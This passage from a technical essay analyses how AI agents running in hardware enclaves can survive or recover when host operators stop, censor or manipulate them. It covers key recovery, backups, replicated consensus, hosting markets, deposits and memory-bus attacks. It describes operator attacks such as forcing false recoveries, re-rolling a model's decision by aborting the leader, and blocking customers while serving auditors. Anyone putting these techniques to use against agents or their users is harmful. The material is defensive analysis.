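This works well after a crash, but the submissions travel through the host. Suppose the agent submits every hour, and the contract allows recovery after three misses. At 09:30, the operator starts dropping the submissions while letting the agent run. The contract doesn't receive those due at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, and recovery becomes possible although the agent never failed. An honest administrator who tries to contact the agent first won't learn that it is still running if the operator drops those messages too.

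If the key goes to a new enclave, two agents hold it, and both may pay the same invoice when the operator reconnects the original. If it goes to an ordinary computer, a person can spend the money of an agent that is still working. An operator who is also the backup administrator, or who has bribed the administrator, could get a key he could not have read from the enclave just by blocking the agent's submissions for a few hours, provided any other approvers believed the agent had crashed.

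Phala does not discuss false triggers. The most important safeguard would be to release the key only to an enclave that passes attestation for the same code. An operator could then still cause a duplicate of the agent to start, but couldn't take the key.

Requiring more missed submissions before recovery starts makes accidental recoveries rarer but doesn't stop an operator from causing one deliberately. If ordinary faults stop 1% of hourly submissions, independently of one another, a contract that acts on a single miss would start about 88 false recoveries a year. Requiring three misses in a row would reduce this to about one a century, although real network faults tend to come in clusters. An operator who blocks every submission would still trigger a recovery, only two hours later.

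Conversely, the operator could make the agent appear to be running after it has stopped. If every submission contained the same encrypted key and the contract accepted repeats, he could switch the agent off and keep resending an old submission, so recovery would never start. The agent should therefore sign each submission together with something nobody could have known earlier, such as the fingerprint of a recent block.

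OutLayer, a platform that runs agents with accounts on the NEAR blockchain, handles recovery differently, by replacing the agent's keys. By default, its enclaves derive these keys with the help of a threshold network. A user can take over the account if the service shuts down, or leave at any time. The user generates a new key, and the account's contract deletes all of OutLayer's keys and installs the new one in a single step. The old enclave then can't spend the account's money, even if it is still running.

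This is possible because a NEAR account can change the keys it accepts. But the user then has full control of the account, and OutLayer's enclaves refuse to serve it again. The design suits an agent that works for its owner, but not one whose customers rely on the owner being unable to take the money.

### Backing up an agent's memory

A key service can recompute a wallet key from a few labels, but not a month of conversations. An agent that recovers only its keys can pay its supplier but may have no record of how much it owes. The blockchain would show its past payments, though not the invoices or instructions behind them.

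In dstack, the agent encrypts its saved data with a key from the key service, and the deployer can store copies with an outside provider. Any approved machine can then download a copy and ask the service for the key. However, the disk key depends on identifiers for both the application and the instance, and zkSecurity explains that the instance identifier comes from a random seed created when the agent first starts. A deployer who backs up the disk but loses the seed could therefore be left with a copy that the replacement machine can't open.

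Passwords for outside services are easier to carry over. The deployer encrypts them with the application's public key before sending them to the host, and every approved instance can get the matching private key. The same encrypted file therefore works on a replacement machine, but it won't include password changes the agent made later.

Working memory is harder to preserve, because a backup contains only what the agent has written to disk. If the agent backs up every hour and the machine fails at a random moment, the agent loses half an hour of work on average. An operator can make it lose nearly the full hour by cutting the power just before the next backup. If he drops the backups for a week first, the agent loses the whole week.

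To prevent this, the agent can ask the storage provider for a signed receipt for each backup. If the receipts stop, the agent can refuse new customers or stop making new promises until the receipts resume, which slows its work but leaves it with less to lose. The storage provider could still delete the backup or refuse to return it, so the agent needs copies with more than one provider. It also needs rollback protection in case someone supplies a stale backup.

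### Where the stopping power goes

The host operator can end an agent permanently by switching off one machine, unless the agent's keys are portable and copies of its memory are stored elsewhere. In that case, the operator can stop the agent only until someone starts it on another machine, so it is no longer worth paying the operator $10,000 to restart the original. But the agent can't resume without the service that supplies its keys, so whoever runs or governs that service gains some of the power the operator has lost.

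A host operator can stop an agent immediately, but a key service usually can't, because a running agent already has its keys in memory. The service can prevent the agent from restarting, and when keys rotate, it can also cut off a running agent from its newly saved data.

A key service also affects many more agents. Zhou and Yin report that in September 2024 Phala's earlier network had 11 key machines and about 39,570 machines running applications. Each key machine has its own host operator, who can switch it off like any other enclave. Zhou and Yin acknowledge that the key service is a single point of failure, but argue that its code is short enough to review thoroughly and that it takes instructions only from the blockchain. Those are good defences against a break-in, but they don't stop operators from switching the machines off. zkSecurity's audit did not cover the key service itself.

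If the contract's owner removes a machine from the list, the blockchain records the change publicly and permanently, so this refusal is easier to see than a host's. There is no such record when the operator of a key machine ignores a request, and the agent again has to guess why nobody answered.

Requiring several people to approve a change reduces any one person's power to approve bad code, but can make it easier to block a needed change. Lit Protocol, which uses Phala's key service, controls its contracts through a wallet that requires several signatures, so no single party can change the approved code. Phala gives the example of requiring four of six signers. Under that rule, three signers who refuse or have lost their keys can prevent the owner from approving a replacement machine.

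Phala sells hosting and also operates the shared contract, so a customer who uses both depends on one company to keep the agent running and to allow it to restart. A deployer can avoid this by running a separate key service, but then the deployer can refuse to give the agent its keys. A company usually wants that power over its own assistant. But if strangers have paid money to an agent because its deployer gave up control of it, they would want someone else to run the key service.

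## Running one agent on several hosts

A key service lets a deployer restart an agent on another machine, but somebody still has to notice that the first machine has stopped and start the second. *Resilient apps use multiple Machines* (2025), a guide from the cloud company Fly.io, warns that when a physical host fails, its virtual machines go down and do not automatically start on another. A deployer who wants an agent to keep working after one host's operator stops it has to arrange other hosts in advance.

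### Cold spares, standbys and active copies

The cheapest arrangement is a cold spare, a machine that the deployer has approved but not started. The deployer pays very little for it. Phala, for example, charges for a stopped copy's disk but not for computing. But suppose the operator stops the agent that pays a supplier every Friday, just as the payment is due at 09:00, and the deployer notices at noon. The agent has then been offline for three hours, and because the spare loads the previous night's backup, it has no record of that morning's work.

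A standby is already running, receives each change the agent saves, and takes over when the agent's heartbeats stop. This shortens the gap to perhaps a minute, but two machines can't reliably determine which of them is in charge. If the link between them breaks, the standby receives nothing, just as it would if the first machine had stopped, so it may take over from an agent that is still working.

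With active copies, three or more enclaves run the agent and agree on each step before it takes effect. Engineers call this state machine replication. A majority decides when to replace a missing copy, and the remaining copies already have the agreed history.

| Arrangement | Typical gap after a host stops | Work lost | Who decides to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spare | Minutes to days | Everything since the last backup | A person or a monitoring program |
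| Standby | Seconds to minutes | Changes not yet copied | The standby, which may be mistaken |
| Active copies | Seconds | Only steps the group had not agreed on | A majority of the copies |

### What a liveness guarantee promises

For one machine, guest-side liveness meant that a guest ready to run would eventually run. For a group of n hosts, the guarantee is conditional:

If at most f hosts fail, and messages between the others eventually arrive within some finite time, the group eventually processes every request that reaches a working host.

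Here, a host fails if its operator halts, pauses or disconnects it, or drops its messages. The protocol cannot check that f is large enough, so whoever sets up the group has to judge how many hosts might fail together, including those whose operators might collude. If f is two and three operators agree to switch off their machines, the guarantee no longer applies.

The condition about messages matters because some published protocols don't handle lost messages. *On the Correctness of Speculative Consensus* (2022) notes that MinBFT, a well-known protocol built on trusted hardware, needs reliable communication and, as originally presented, has no way to handle message loss. A practical system has to resend messages.

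"Eventually" sets no deadline. A group can satisfy the guarantee and still top up a loan's collateral ten minutes too late.

*Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (Gao et al., 2022) distinguishes safety, which requires that working members never return conflicting results, from liveness, which requires that they eventually return results. The standard protocols it describes preserve safety however late messages arrive, but give up liveness when the network is unreliable. An operator who delays messages can therefore stop such a group, but can't make half its members record a payment to one supplier while the rest record a payment to another.

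Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) why these protocols need an assumption about timing. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group reaches a decision when even one member may crash. The other members can't distinguish a crashed member from a slow one, so they may wait forever for its message or go ahead without a message that matters. In the proof, an adversary who controls the order of delivery can always keep the group undecided.

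Most practical protocols avoid this result by assuming partial synchrony, which means that message delays have a finite but possibly unknown limit. The members can keep lengthening their timeouts until the timeouts exceed that limit.

The members can also toss a shared coin, since the proof covers only deterministic protocols. *Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) describes a protocol, NxBFT, that generates the coin inside enclaves and can keep making decisions however long messages take. But readmitting a crashed member still requires timely messages. Its enclave has lost its state, and the other members have to agree on everything it sent before the crash. If delays are unlimited, none of them can be sure it has received the same messages as the rest. A group that can't readmit a lost host can tolerate fewer further failures.

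### How many hosts a group needs

If f hosts may be down, the group has to be able to decide with answers from the other n − f. Any two decisions must also have at least one host in common, or the second could ignore the first. Two sets of n − f hosts are certain to overlap only if

2(n − f) > n, which means n > 2f.

The smallest such group has 2f + 1 hosts. Three hosts can survive one crash, and five can survive two.

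Hosts that lie need a larger group. Suppose A, B and C run an agent on ordinary machines, and A's operator is dishonest. A proposes "pay the invoice" to B and "reject the invoice" to C, and tells each that it votes for the version it sent them. B and C each count two votes out of three and act on opposite decisions. To prevent this, the overlap between two decisions must contain an honest host, so it must be larger than f:

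2(n − f) − n > f, which means n > 3f.

The group now needs at least 3f + 1 hosts to tolerate f dishonest ones. With four hosts, one of them dishonest, each decision needs three votes. Any two sets of three share at least two hosts, so at least one shared host is honest.

*Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) uses the same three-host example to explain how trusted hardware brings the number of hosts needed back down to 2f + 1. A counter inside each enclave numbers outgoing messages in sequence and never reuses a number. Host A therefore can't send "pay" to B and "reject" to C both as message 8. If it sends "reject" to C as message 9, C finds that message 8 is missing and does not accept message 9.

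Researchers have disagreed about whether the smaller groups, of 2f + 1 hosts, work well. A customer who doesn't trust any single host may wait for f + 1 matching answers, but f of the f + 1 hosts that made a decision may then refuse to answer. A paper by Gupta and colleagues included this lack of responsiveness among its objections to the smaller groups. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) argues in response that the problem isn't specific to trusted hardware and that designers can fix it without adding hosts or losing speed. For an agent that runs entirely in enclaves, one signed answer can be enough, because the host can't forge it.

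An agent in an enclave can be expected to fail only by stopping, except that, as Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues (2023) point out in *RR*, the enclave may restart with old saved data. In their design, a restarted host flags its answers as suspicious until enough other hosts have confirmed its data. While some answers carry this flag, the group waits for more answers. This protects against such rollbacks, and in their tests it had between 1.25 and 55 times the throughput of a protocol for arbitrary faults, which assumes that any faulty host may give false answers.

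### Five hosts and three owners

If each of five hosts is up 99% of the time and they fail independently, the probability that at least three are down is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

The group therefore has a working majority about 99.999% of the time.

| Hosts | Hosts that must be up | Time available | Expected outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 88 hours |
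| 3 | 2 | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 5.2 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 18 minutes |

A group needs four hosts to tolerate one host that sends false information, and seven to tolerate two. A group of seven does slightly worse than a group of five because five of the seven hosts have to be running.

If one operator owns three of the five hosts, he can stop the group by himself, because the other two can't form a majority. If his three hosts also fail together, for example because they share a power supply, the group is up only 99% of the time, the same as a single machine.

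An operator who owns two of the five hosts can't stop the group alone, but he can make it less reliable. If he switches off both, the group stops whenever any of the other three is down, which is 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% of the time. This raises the expected downtime from five minutes a year to about 11 days, and anyone investigating an outage would trace it to an accidental failure on someone else's machine.

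Dinis and colleagues give an example with ten copies in four data centres. One company runs two of the data centres, with two copies in each, and two other companies each run one data centre with three copies. They allow for up to three copies being unreachable at once, because any one data centre might crash, and up to four being rolled back, because one company controls four.

To allow for a hostile operator, the first number should also be four, because the company with two data centres can switch both off. A group that waits for seven of the ten copies to store each change would survive the loss of any one data centre, but would stop if that company withdrew. Waiting for six would let it continue, and each change would still survive a rollback of four copies because at least two others would have it.

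Separate ownership doesn't make hosts fully independent, because they may run the same software. No single owner could have switched off Sapphire, a blockchain for confidential contracts, but the computers that run it stopped producing blocks in October 2025, according to Oasis' *Previous incidents* (2025). Oasis reported that the investigation took much longer because the foundation behind the network ran none of these computers and staff had to ask the independent operators for logs.

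An agent's hosts may also depend on the same outside services. Five hosts give little protection if all five query one company's language model or get their keys from one key service.

### When copies give different answers

State machine replication requires that copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs end up in the same state. Language models usually don't meet this requirement. Five copies of an agent asked to reply to a supplier will probably write five different emails, and if the group requires identical answers, it will send none of them.

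Different answers are easy to combine when they are numbers. Chainlink Labs (2025) describes a protocol in which computers called oracles each observe something outside a blockchain, such as a price. The protocol combines their observations into one outcome, and a quorum of oracles signs it. If five oracles report slightly different prices, the group can use the median, which isn't possible with five emails.

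Several validators can run the same agent request on Somnia, a blockchain platform. Its documentation warns that their outputs naturally vary and that the application has to reconcile them. It recommends waiting for three of five answers and advises against requiring all five, because one failed validator would then block the result.

Voting works for a choice between a few options, but it changes the agent's behaviour. If the grant agent approves an application in 20% of runs, the probability that at least three of five independent copies approve it is

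10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

A borderline application now does much worse than it would with one copy. The deployer also pays for five queries to the model instead of one.

The copies can use less computation by agreeing on a single recorded output. One copy, the leader, queries the model and proposes the answer. Once a majority has stored that answer, every copy continues from it and discards any other, without having to agree that it was the best.

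This gives the operator of the leader's host a new opportunity for selective abort. Suppose he wants an approval and can tell that the leader is about to propose a refusal. He disconnects the leader before it sends the proposal. The group then chooses a new leader on another host, and the new leader queries the model again. This raises the chance of approval from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. If he also owns the second leader's host, he can try once more. As with a single host, the remedy is to record a refusal whenever a leader disappears during a decision.

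### Actions that happen twice

The record the group agrees on can differ from what has happened outside it. Suppose the leader pays the supplier and its host loses power before the leader can record the payment. The new leader finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. If the leader instead records the payment first and its host fails before it pays, the new leader finds the invoice marked paid and doesn't pay it.

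The usual solution is to record the intended payment with a one-time number before sending it. A new leader that finds no confirmation sends the same payment with the same number, and the recipient ignores a number it has already processed. Leinweber and Hartenstein use this method for requests from clients. A client that gets no answer from one copy tries another, so the same request may enter the system several times. Each copy stores the last number it processed for each client and skips any request whose number isn't higher.

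The reference number has to come from the shared record. If the language model generates a new one each time, as it did in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the bank cannot recognise a repeated request.

Blockchains such as Ethereum suit this method because each transaction from an account has a number, and the network accepts each number only once. Many other services have no such check, so an email provider, for example, can deliver the same message twice. For those services, the deployer has to choose between an agent that might occasionally repeat an action and one that might occasionally omit it. Repetition is harmless when the agent is sending a supplier a reminder, but not when it is ordering 500 chairs.

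### Leases and cut-off copies

A leader that loses its connection to the group may keep running. If it can still reach the bank, it may go on making payments after the others have replaced it.

The group makes one copy the leader under a 60-second lease, and that copy must stop acting unless a majority renews the lease. The others wait until the lease has certainly expired, allowing for differences between clocks, before choosing a replacement. An operator who halts the leader therefore leaves the agent without one for up to about a minute.

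Leases depend on clocks, and the host may control the time an enclave receives. Oasis's *How to ROFLize an App?* describes how applications in ROFL, Oasis's framework for running programs in enclaves, check the blockchain's records, which also give them a rough time that doesn't rely on the host's clock. Even with a good clock, the leader may send a payment after its lease expires if the host pauses it just after it has checked the lease.

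A late payment will go through unless the recipient can reject it. Each new leader can receive a higher term number than the last and attach it to every action. If the recipient has already received an action from the leader of term 13, it rejects anything from term 12. A smart contract can apply this rule, but an ordinary bank probably won't.

Requiring a majority of the copies to sign each payment gives stronger protection. With five copies, a leader cut off with only one other copy can't collect the three signatures it needs. Each copy must have its own signing key, because the single key that dstack gives every copy would let a cut-off copy spend the agent's money alone. However, majority signing also lets an operator who owns three of the five hosts freeze the wallet.

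### One payment on five hosts

The Friday payment could combine these methods as follows. Five enclaves on five hosts control a wallet contract that requires three signatures.

1. The supplier's invoice for $400 arrives, and a majority of the copies records it.
2. The leader for term 12 queries the language model, which recommends paying. A majority records that answer, so no later leader will ask again.
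3. The leader prepares a $400 payment with the wallet's next transaction number, 57. Three copies record and sign it.
4. The leader sends the payment, and its operator cuts the network. The other copies can't yet tell whether the payment got out.
5. The lease expires, and the remaining four copies choose a leader for term 13. It checks the blockchain, finds no payment numbered 57, and sends the same signed payment.
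6. If the first payment was only delayed, the wallet accepts whichever arrives first and rejects the other.

The operator has delayed the payment by a minute or two. To prevent the payment, he would need to stop two more hosts or block something that all five depend on.

Agreeing on each step adds little to the time the agent already spends waiting for a language model. Without faults, NxBFT can reach a decision every two network round trips. At 150 milliseconds per round trip, the longest Leinweber and Hartenstein tested, recording 40 steps one after another would take at least 12 seconds, compared with at least eight minutes on Ethereum.

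### What platforms offer in 2026

Olas, a blockchain project for running AI agents, documents the most complete version of this design. *What is an agent service* describes a service as several copies of an agent, each run by its own operator. The copies keep a shared record on a small temporary blockchain based on Tendermint, a widely used agreement protocol. When the service has to act, the copies choose a "keeper" to submit the transaction, which typically two-thirds of them must sign. They then check that the transaction succeeded and choose another keeper if it didn't.

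The design assumes that an operator may run a malicious copy, so it needs the larger groups of 3f + 1 copies, where f is the number of malicious copies it can tolerate. With four copies, three have to sign, so any two operators can stop the service by refusing. Olas' *Maintaining and Resetting Consensus in Autonomous Services* (2022) describes a step in which at least two-thirds of the copies have to submit the same count of completed periods. If they can't, the service starts an error-recovery procedure. If the copies had to agree on an email written by a language model, they would first need to share one recorded answer, because each copy might generate different text.

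Most agents that people run with Olas appear to be "sovereign" agents, which have one instance and one operator and can run on a personal computer, rather than decentralised agents, which have several operators. Grigor and colleagues (2025) observed that practical deployments with the optional agreement system were rare. The growth that Olas (2026) reported for the first quarter came from Pearl, an app for running agents on one's own computer. Polystrat, a Pearl agent that trades on prediction markets, had completed nearly 14,700 trades. In May, Valory, a core contributor to Olas, announced in *A short update on Pearl* (2026) that it was closing Polystrat and two other agents to new users. A sovereign agent running on its owner's laptop stops when the laptop shuts down, unless the owner has arranged a replacement.

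Oasis' *Runtime Off-Chain Logic (ROFL)* advertises "uncensorable" registration, management and deployment on a pool of machines that anyone can join. If one operator refuses an application, the deployer can turn to another in the pool, but an open pool doesn't keep the application running when its current host stops.

Oasis' *Deploy* explains how an application can have several replicas. Each replica registers on the blockchain and must keep renewing its registration, so a dead one eventually drops off the list of active replicas. Registration doesn't choose a leader or copy the agent's memory. The worked example runs a single instance on one rented machine. The sample application in Oasis' *Trustless Price Oracle* publishes prices with a threshold of one, and the deployment tool by default picks the provider maintained by the Oasis foundation. Developers can choose other settings, but anyone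 who copies these tutorials gets an agent that one operator can stop.

Oasis' *Verifiable Yield* describes Robin.Markets, one of the live applications on ROFL, which runs an oracle there to calculate how to divide the earnings on prediction-market positions. The contract holding the positions accepts an update only with the oracle's signature. If every instance of the oracle stops, the contract still rejects false updates but receives no valid ones.

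Zhou and colleagues claim that running several instances of a dstack application provides "robust defense" against denial of service. Phala's own guide to replicas describes more limited protection. If one replica's machine goes down, the others keep serving, but they share no memory or files, and Phala doesn't distribute traffic between them. A customer connected to the failed replica has to find another address unless the deployer has added a service that redirects requests. Updating one replica's configuration doesn't update the others.

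Phala advises against replicas for a program that keeps its data only on a local disk, or that assumes nothing else writes to an outside resource it uses. An agent with its own memory and wallet usually does both, so its developer would have to add the shared record, the leader and the one-time numbers before replicating it. Three replicas cost three times as much as one, and adding a replica can take time. If a smart contract governs the keys, the deployer needs either a private key to register the new machine automatically or approval from a wallet with several signers, according to Phala's *Replicating CVMs*.

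Phala's guide to replicas, Olas's description of agent services and Oasis's deployment guide describe how failover should work, but none reports a test in which a host was switched off and the agent's recovery timed. The experimental evidence comes from simpler software. Leinweber and Hartenstein ran NxBFT with up to 40 copies and found that crashes hardly affected its throughput. They assumed that operators would not attack their own enclaves and would cooperate during maintenance. Those assumptions suit a federation of transport companies better than a group of anonymous hosts.

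The design is also used commercially for price data. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Chainlink as the dominant supplier of price data to blockchains, with several oracles observing each cryptocurrency's price independently. An oracle is easy to replace because its task is small and its answers are numbers. To show that an agent can also be replaced easily, a developer would have to cut off the leader's host during a payment, then check that the remaining copies finished the task, kept the agent's memory and paid only once.

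## Hosting markets, deposits and the concentration of hosts

A deployer who wants to run an agent on five hosts has to find five operators, and may have to replace one at short notice. Hosting markets make this easier by letting people rent out suitable machines, often through a blockchain that records the leases and holds the rent. An operator who stops an agent does less damage if the deployer can rent another machine within minutes. But a market gives little protection if operators lose nothing by breaking a lease, or if they all rent their own machines from the same cloud company.

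### How a rental works

Marlin Oyster is a market for enclave hosting. According to Marlin's *Definitions* and Marlin's *Actors*, a rental there goes as follows:

1. An operator registers on the marketplace. Its control plane, a program that automates most of its work, publishes the machine types, regions and prices it offers.
2. A customer creates a job, giving a machine type, a region, a price and the web address of the enclave's image. The blockchain records the job.
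3. The customer puts USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, into an escrow for that job.
4. The operator's control plane detects the job, starts a machine and loads the enclave.
5. The enclave runs until the customer closes the job or stops paying enough for it.

On Akash, a market for general computing, providers bid for each customer's deployment.

The deployer then checks the enclave's attestation, which needs extra care when a stranger owns the machine. Chutes is a network whose "miners" supply machines for running AI models. In *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*, Agar describes how a miner could pass the attestation request to a genuine enclave and then redirect the customer's login to an unprotected machine. To prevent this, the attestation has to include the key that identifies the machine at login, and the customer's software has to check that key. Chutes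 has moved all its models into enclaves, but Agar says its enclaves for agents, which don't need a graphics processor, are still in development.

To move an agent, the deployer rents a second machine, checks its attestation, and restores the agent's keys and latest backup there. Zhou and colleagues designed dstack to run the same software on hardware from different makers, so a deployer can also move an agent off a processor with a known flaw.

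The customer on Oyster can be a smart contract, and an agent with a wallet could pay its own rent, but its payments travel through the host. Suppose the rent is $0.50 an hour and the agent adds $12 to the escrow each day. The operator can block the payment, wait for the escrow to run out and then end the job without breaking any rule. If the escrow always held a month's rent, $360, the operator would have to block payments for a month, and anyone watching the blockchain could see the balance falling and top it up.

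### Who can end a lease

On Oyster, only the customer can manage a job, but the operator may stop it if the escrow runs low or the customer isn't paying a high enough price. If operators can raise that price during a job, they can get rid of an agent by charging more than its owner will pay. Agar reports that Chutes, as a customer, left a provider that had tried to raise its prices massively.

Marlin's *Parameters* lists an exit cool-down period for jobs but, as of March 2026, left its length blank. According to Marlin's *Stop jobs*, a customer needs two steps and a long wait to stop a job, and Marlin plans to replace this process with a single instant step.

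Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* sets out a notice period that a provider must give before taking back a machine. The customer can require a minimum period, and a provider's bid must meet or exceed it. The blockchain stores the agreed period with the lease. The provider sends a message to start the notice period and can't close the lease until it ends. The customer can leave at any time and pays the full rate until they do.

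| | Marlin Oyster | Akash, with a notice period |
|---|---|---|
| When the customer can end the lease | At any time, after a two-step request | At any time |
| When the host can end it | When the escrow or the price is too low | When the notice period has ended |
| Notice the host must give | Not yet set | The period agreed in the bid |
| What the host loses by stopping early | Some of its deposit, once Marlin sets the amount | Rent, once the customer closes the lease |

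Even if a blockchain's rules prevent a lease from being recorded as closed, the operator can still switch off the machine. A 48-hour notice period protects an agent from a provider who wants the hardware back for a better-paying customer, but not from an operator who wants the agent to miss a deadline, because he would cut the power without giving notice.

Phala Cloud runs on machines from hosting companies such as OVH and OpenMetal, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual. A customer on good terms with Phala may therefore still lose the machine because of a dispute between Phala and a hosting company the customer has never dealt with. The essay recommends Phala Cloud as a viable option, which Ritual itself uses, but warns of dependence on a single vendor and limited capacity as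 more agents arrive.

### A deposit that repays the customers

A market can make it expensive for operators to stop an agent by requiring each operator to pay a deposit and taking it away if the agent stops. *FastKitten* (Das, Eckey and colleagues, 2019) describes such a scheme for enclaves that hold money on the Bitcoin blockchain. Its test applications included online poker.

Suppose three players each stake $100. The operator of the enclave has to deposit as much as all the players together, $300.

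1. The enclave creates a wallet key, and the operator pays $300 into the wallet.
2. The enclave prepares a penalty transaction, which pays $100 of the operator's money to each player. The blockchain will not accept it before a set final time.
3. Each player checks the attestation and receives the penalty transaction, and only then stakes $100.
4. If the game finishes, the enclave signs a transaction that pays out the winnings and returns the operator's $300.
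5. If the game has not finished by the final time, any player can publish the penalty transaction.

The transactions in steps 2 and 4 both spend the operator's deposit, so the blockchain can accept only one of them. If the operator unplugs the machine for good, each player gets $100 from the operator's deposit. The players' original $300 stays locked, because only the enclave had the key.

The scheme also works if the operator is secretly helping the losing players. Suppose two players are each about to lose $100 to the third. If the game finishes, the operator and the two losers together lose $200. If the operator cuts the power, the losers' $200 in stakes is locked and he forfeits $300, of which $200 goes to the losers, so together they lose $300. Stopping the game therefore costs them $100 more than finishing it. That margin always equals the honest player's stake, so an operator with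 a $150 side bet against the winner would still profit from cutting the power.

### Deciding who fell silent

The poker game can also stall when a player doesn't send a move. The enclave can't distinguish a player who sent nothing from an operator who dropped the message, which was also Ben's problem in the auction. Das and colleagues solve this by holding the operator responsible unless he can prove that the player sent nothing.

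To prove that a player hasn't sent a move, the operator posts a challenge on the blockchain containing the enclave's signed output from the previous round and a tiny payment to the player. The player can read the challenge without going through the operator, and answers by returning the payment in a transaction that includes the missing move. The operator then passes the move to the enclave and the game continues.

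If the player doesn't answer in time, the operator gives the enclave the relevant blocks as evidence. The enclave ends the game and returns everyone's money except the silent player's stake, which stays locked. The operator can't fake this evidence, because the enclave checks that the blocks extend a chain it already tracks and that enough later blocks confirm them. If the operator neither forwards the player's move nor posts a challenge, the game can't continue and the operator loses his deposit at the final time.

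A malicious player can force a challenge in every round, but has to split the cost of the transaction fees with the operator. Das and colleagues estimated that a challenge or a response cost between 5 and 54 cents at November 2018 prices.

The final time has to be late enough for an honest operator to deal with a challenge in every round. Das and colleagues set it at

(3 + 2m) × (δ + k) blocks after the start,

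where m is the number of rounds, δ is the most blocks a transaction may have to wait before the blockchain includes it, and k is the number of later blocks needed to confirm it. With ten rounds, and with δ and k both equal to 6, this is 23 × 12 = 276 blocks, or about 46 hours at Bitcoin's average of ten minutes per block. In their tests, a poker match among ten players took 45 milliseconds of computing. The operator could therefore pause the game for most of two days and keep his deposit, provided he finished in time.

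This is a serious drawback for an agent with deadlines. FastKitten also requires a fixed list of participants and a limit on the number of rounds, whereas an agent may serve strangers indefinitely. Under FastKitten, an operator hosting an agent that holds $1 million for its customers would have to lock up $1 million of his own. *POSE* (2022), a later design, avoids these limits. According to the paper, it needs no deposit from the enclaves' owners because other enclaves act as watchdogs and ensure that execution continues, so it depends on having several hosts.

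A deposit also doesn't penalise an operator who finishes on time but chooses among several results. Wilde and colleagues found that FastKitten's fixed group of participants can detect an old state but can't prevent cloning when the program makes random choices.

### How large a deposit must be

Suppose an operator gains G by stopping an agent, the deposit is D, and the probability that the market blames him and takes the deposit is p. His expected penalty is pD, so stopping doesn't pay if

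pD > G, which means D > G / p.

If he gains $100 and has a 50% chance of being blamed, the deposit must exceed $200.

| Chance of blame | Deposit needed to deter a gain of $100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $100 |
| 50% | More than $200 |
| 10% | More than $1,000 |
| 1% | More than $10,000 |

The operator may also lose future rent, which lowers the deposit needed. But the market usually doesn't know the operator's gain, G, because it may come from a trade somewhere else. An agent that moves $500 on Monday and $500,000 on Tuesday would need a different deposit each day. Marlin's operators deposit a token called POND, so the deposit loses half its value if the token's price halves.

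Rent has to compensate honest operators for the risk of false blame. If an operator has a $10,000 deposit and a 1% chance each month of losing it because of someone else's network fault, the expected cost is $100 a month. The rent must cover this as well as whatever the $10,000 could have earned elsewhere. Making it easier to convict operators raises the chance of convicting a guilty one and so allows a smaller deposit, but it also makes false convictions more likely.

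In FastKitten, p is close to 100% for a permanent stoppage because the penalty depends only on whether the game finished by the final time. A hosting market could adapt the idea. Anyone who got no reply from the agent could post their request on the blockchain, and the host would lose its deposit unless it posted the agent's signed reply within an hour. This would catch a host that blocked one customer and served everyone else. Posting a request would incur a fee, and the host could still delay replies by up to an hour.

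### Marlin's auditors

Marlin's design instead uses auditors, who regularly contact each enclave to check that it is running. Marlin's *Monitoring Protocol* and the longer *Monitoring protocol for Oyster Instances* explain how the design prevents auditors from skipping the work. At the start of each period, the enclave picks a secret random number. When an auditor contacts it, the enclave replies with a single bit calculated from that number, the auditor's address and the time slot. The auditor posts the bit on the blockchain. After the period ends, the host has to publish the secret number so that anyone can check the bits. An auditor who guessed instead of contacting the enclave would be right half the time and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks.

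An enclave's operator can lose part of its deposit if most of the enclave's auditors report that it was unavailable, and longer outages lead to larger losses. The operator can also lose part of the deposit if the host fails to publish the secret number, even because of an accidental crash.

Marlin acknowledges that nobody can verify an auditor's report that an enclave didn't respond, just as nobody could verify Ben's. It chooses auditors at random, assumes that at least two-thirds of them are honest, and pays only for proof that an enclave was available. It is also concerned about auditors for hire, who would behave honestly most of the time but collude to get a particular operator penalised.

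The more serious weakness is that a host might serve the auditors and block the customers. Auditors connect through Tor to hide their addresses from the host. But Tor's exit addresses are public, so a host could admit Tor traffic and drop a customer's direct connection. Marlin calls selective blocking an open problem and says its assumption that audits look like ordinary traffic is weak. If an operator blocks only one customer, p could be so close to zero that no affordable deposit would deter him.

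Marlin also accepts that a penalty won't prevent a stoppage that earns the operator more than the penalty costs. It recommends designing applications to survive the loss of an enclave. In March 2026, its documentation still listed the deposit per job, the number of auditors and the length of each audit period as "TBD", so a customer couldn't tell from the published rules how much an operator would lose.

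In a related product for short computing tasks, Marlin lets other people contribute to an operator's deposit and share the rewards and penalties. An operator who contributed a tenth of the deposit might bear only a tenth of any penalty, so the deposit would need to be ten times larger to have the same effect on him.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers showed that an operator with physical access to the machine could do more than stop the agent. In the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks, the attacker fits a device to the memory bus, which connects a processor to its memory modules, and intercepts the traffic. Deposits are designed on the assumption that stopping the agent is the worst an operator can do.

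According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap attack took 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a signing key from a machine running SGX with DDR4 memory. With that key, the researchers could forge attestation quotes. They joined the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, and received the secret seed that it shares among its trusted machines. The TEE.fail attack, disclosed a month later, took about 15 minutes and worked on the newer DDR5 memory and on TDX. Its researchers forged a quote describing nonsensical software, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

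Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from their threat models, as they do denial of service. Intel can't fix the flaw with a software update, so affected machines will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

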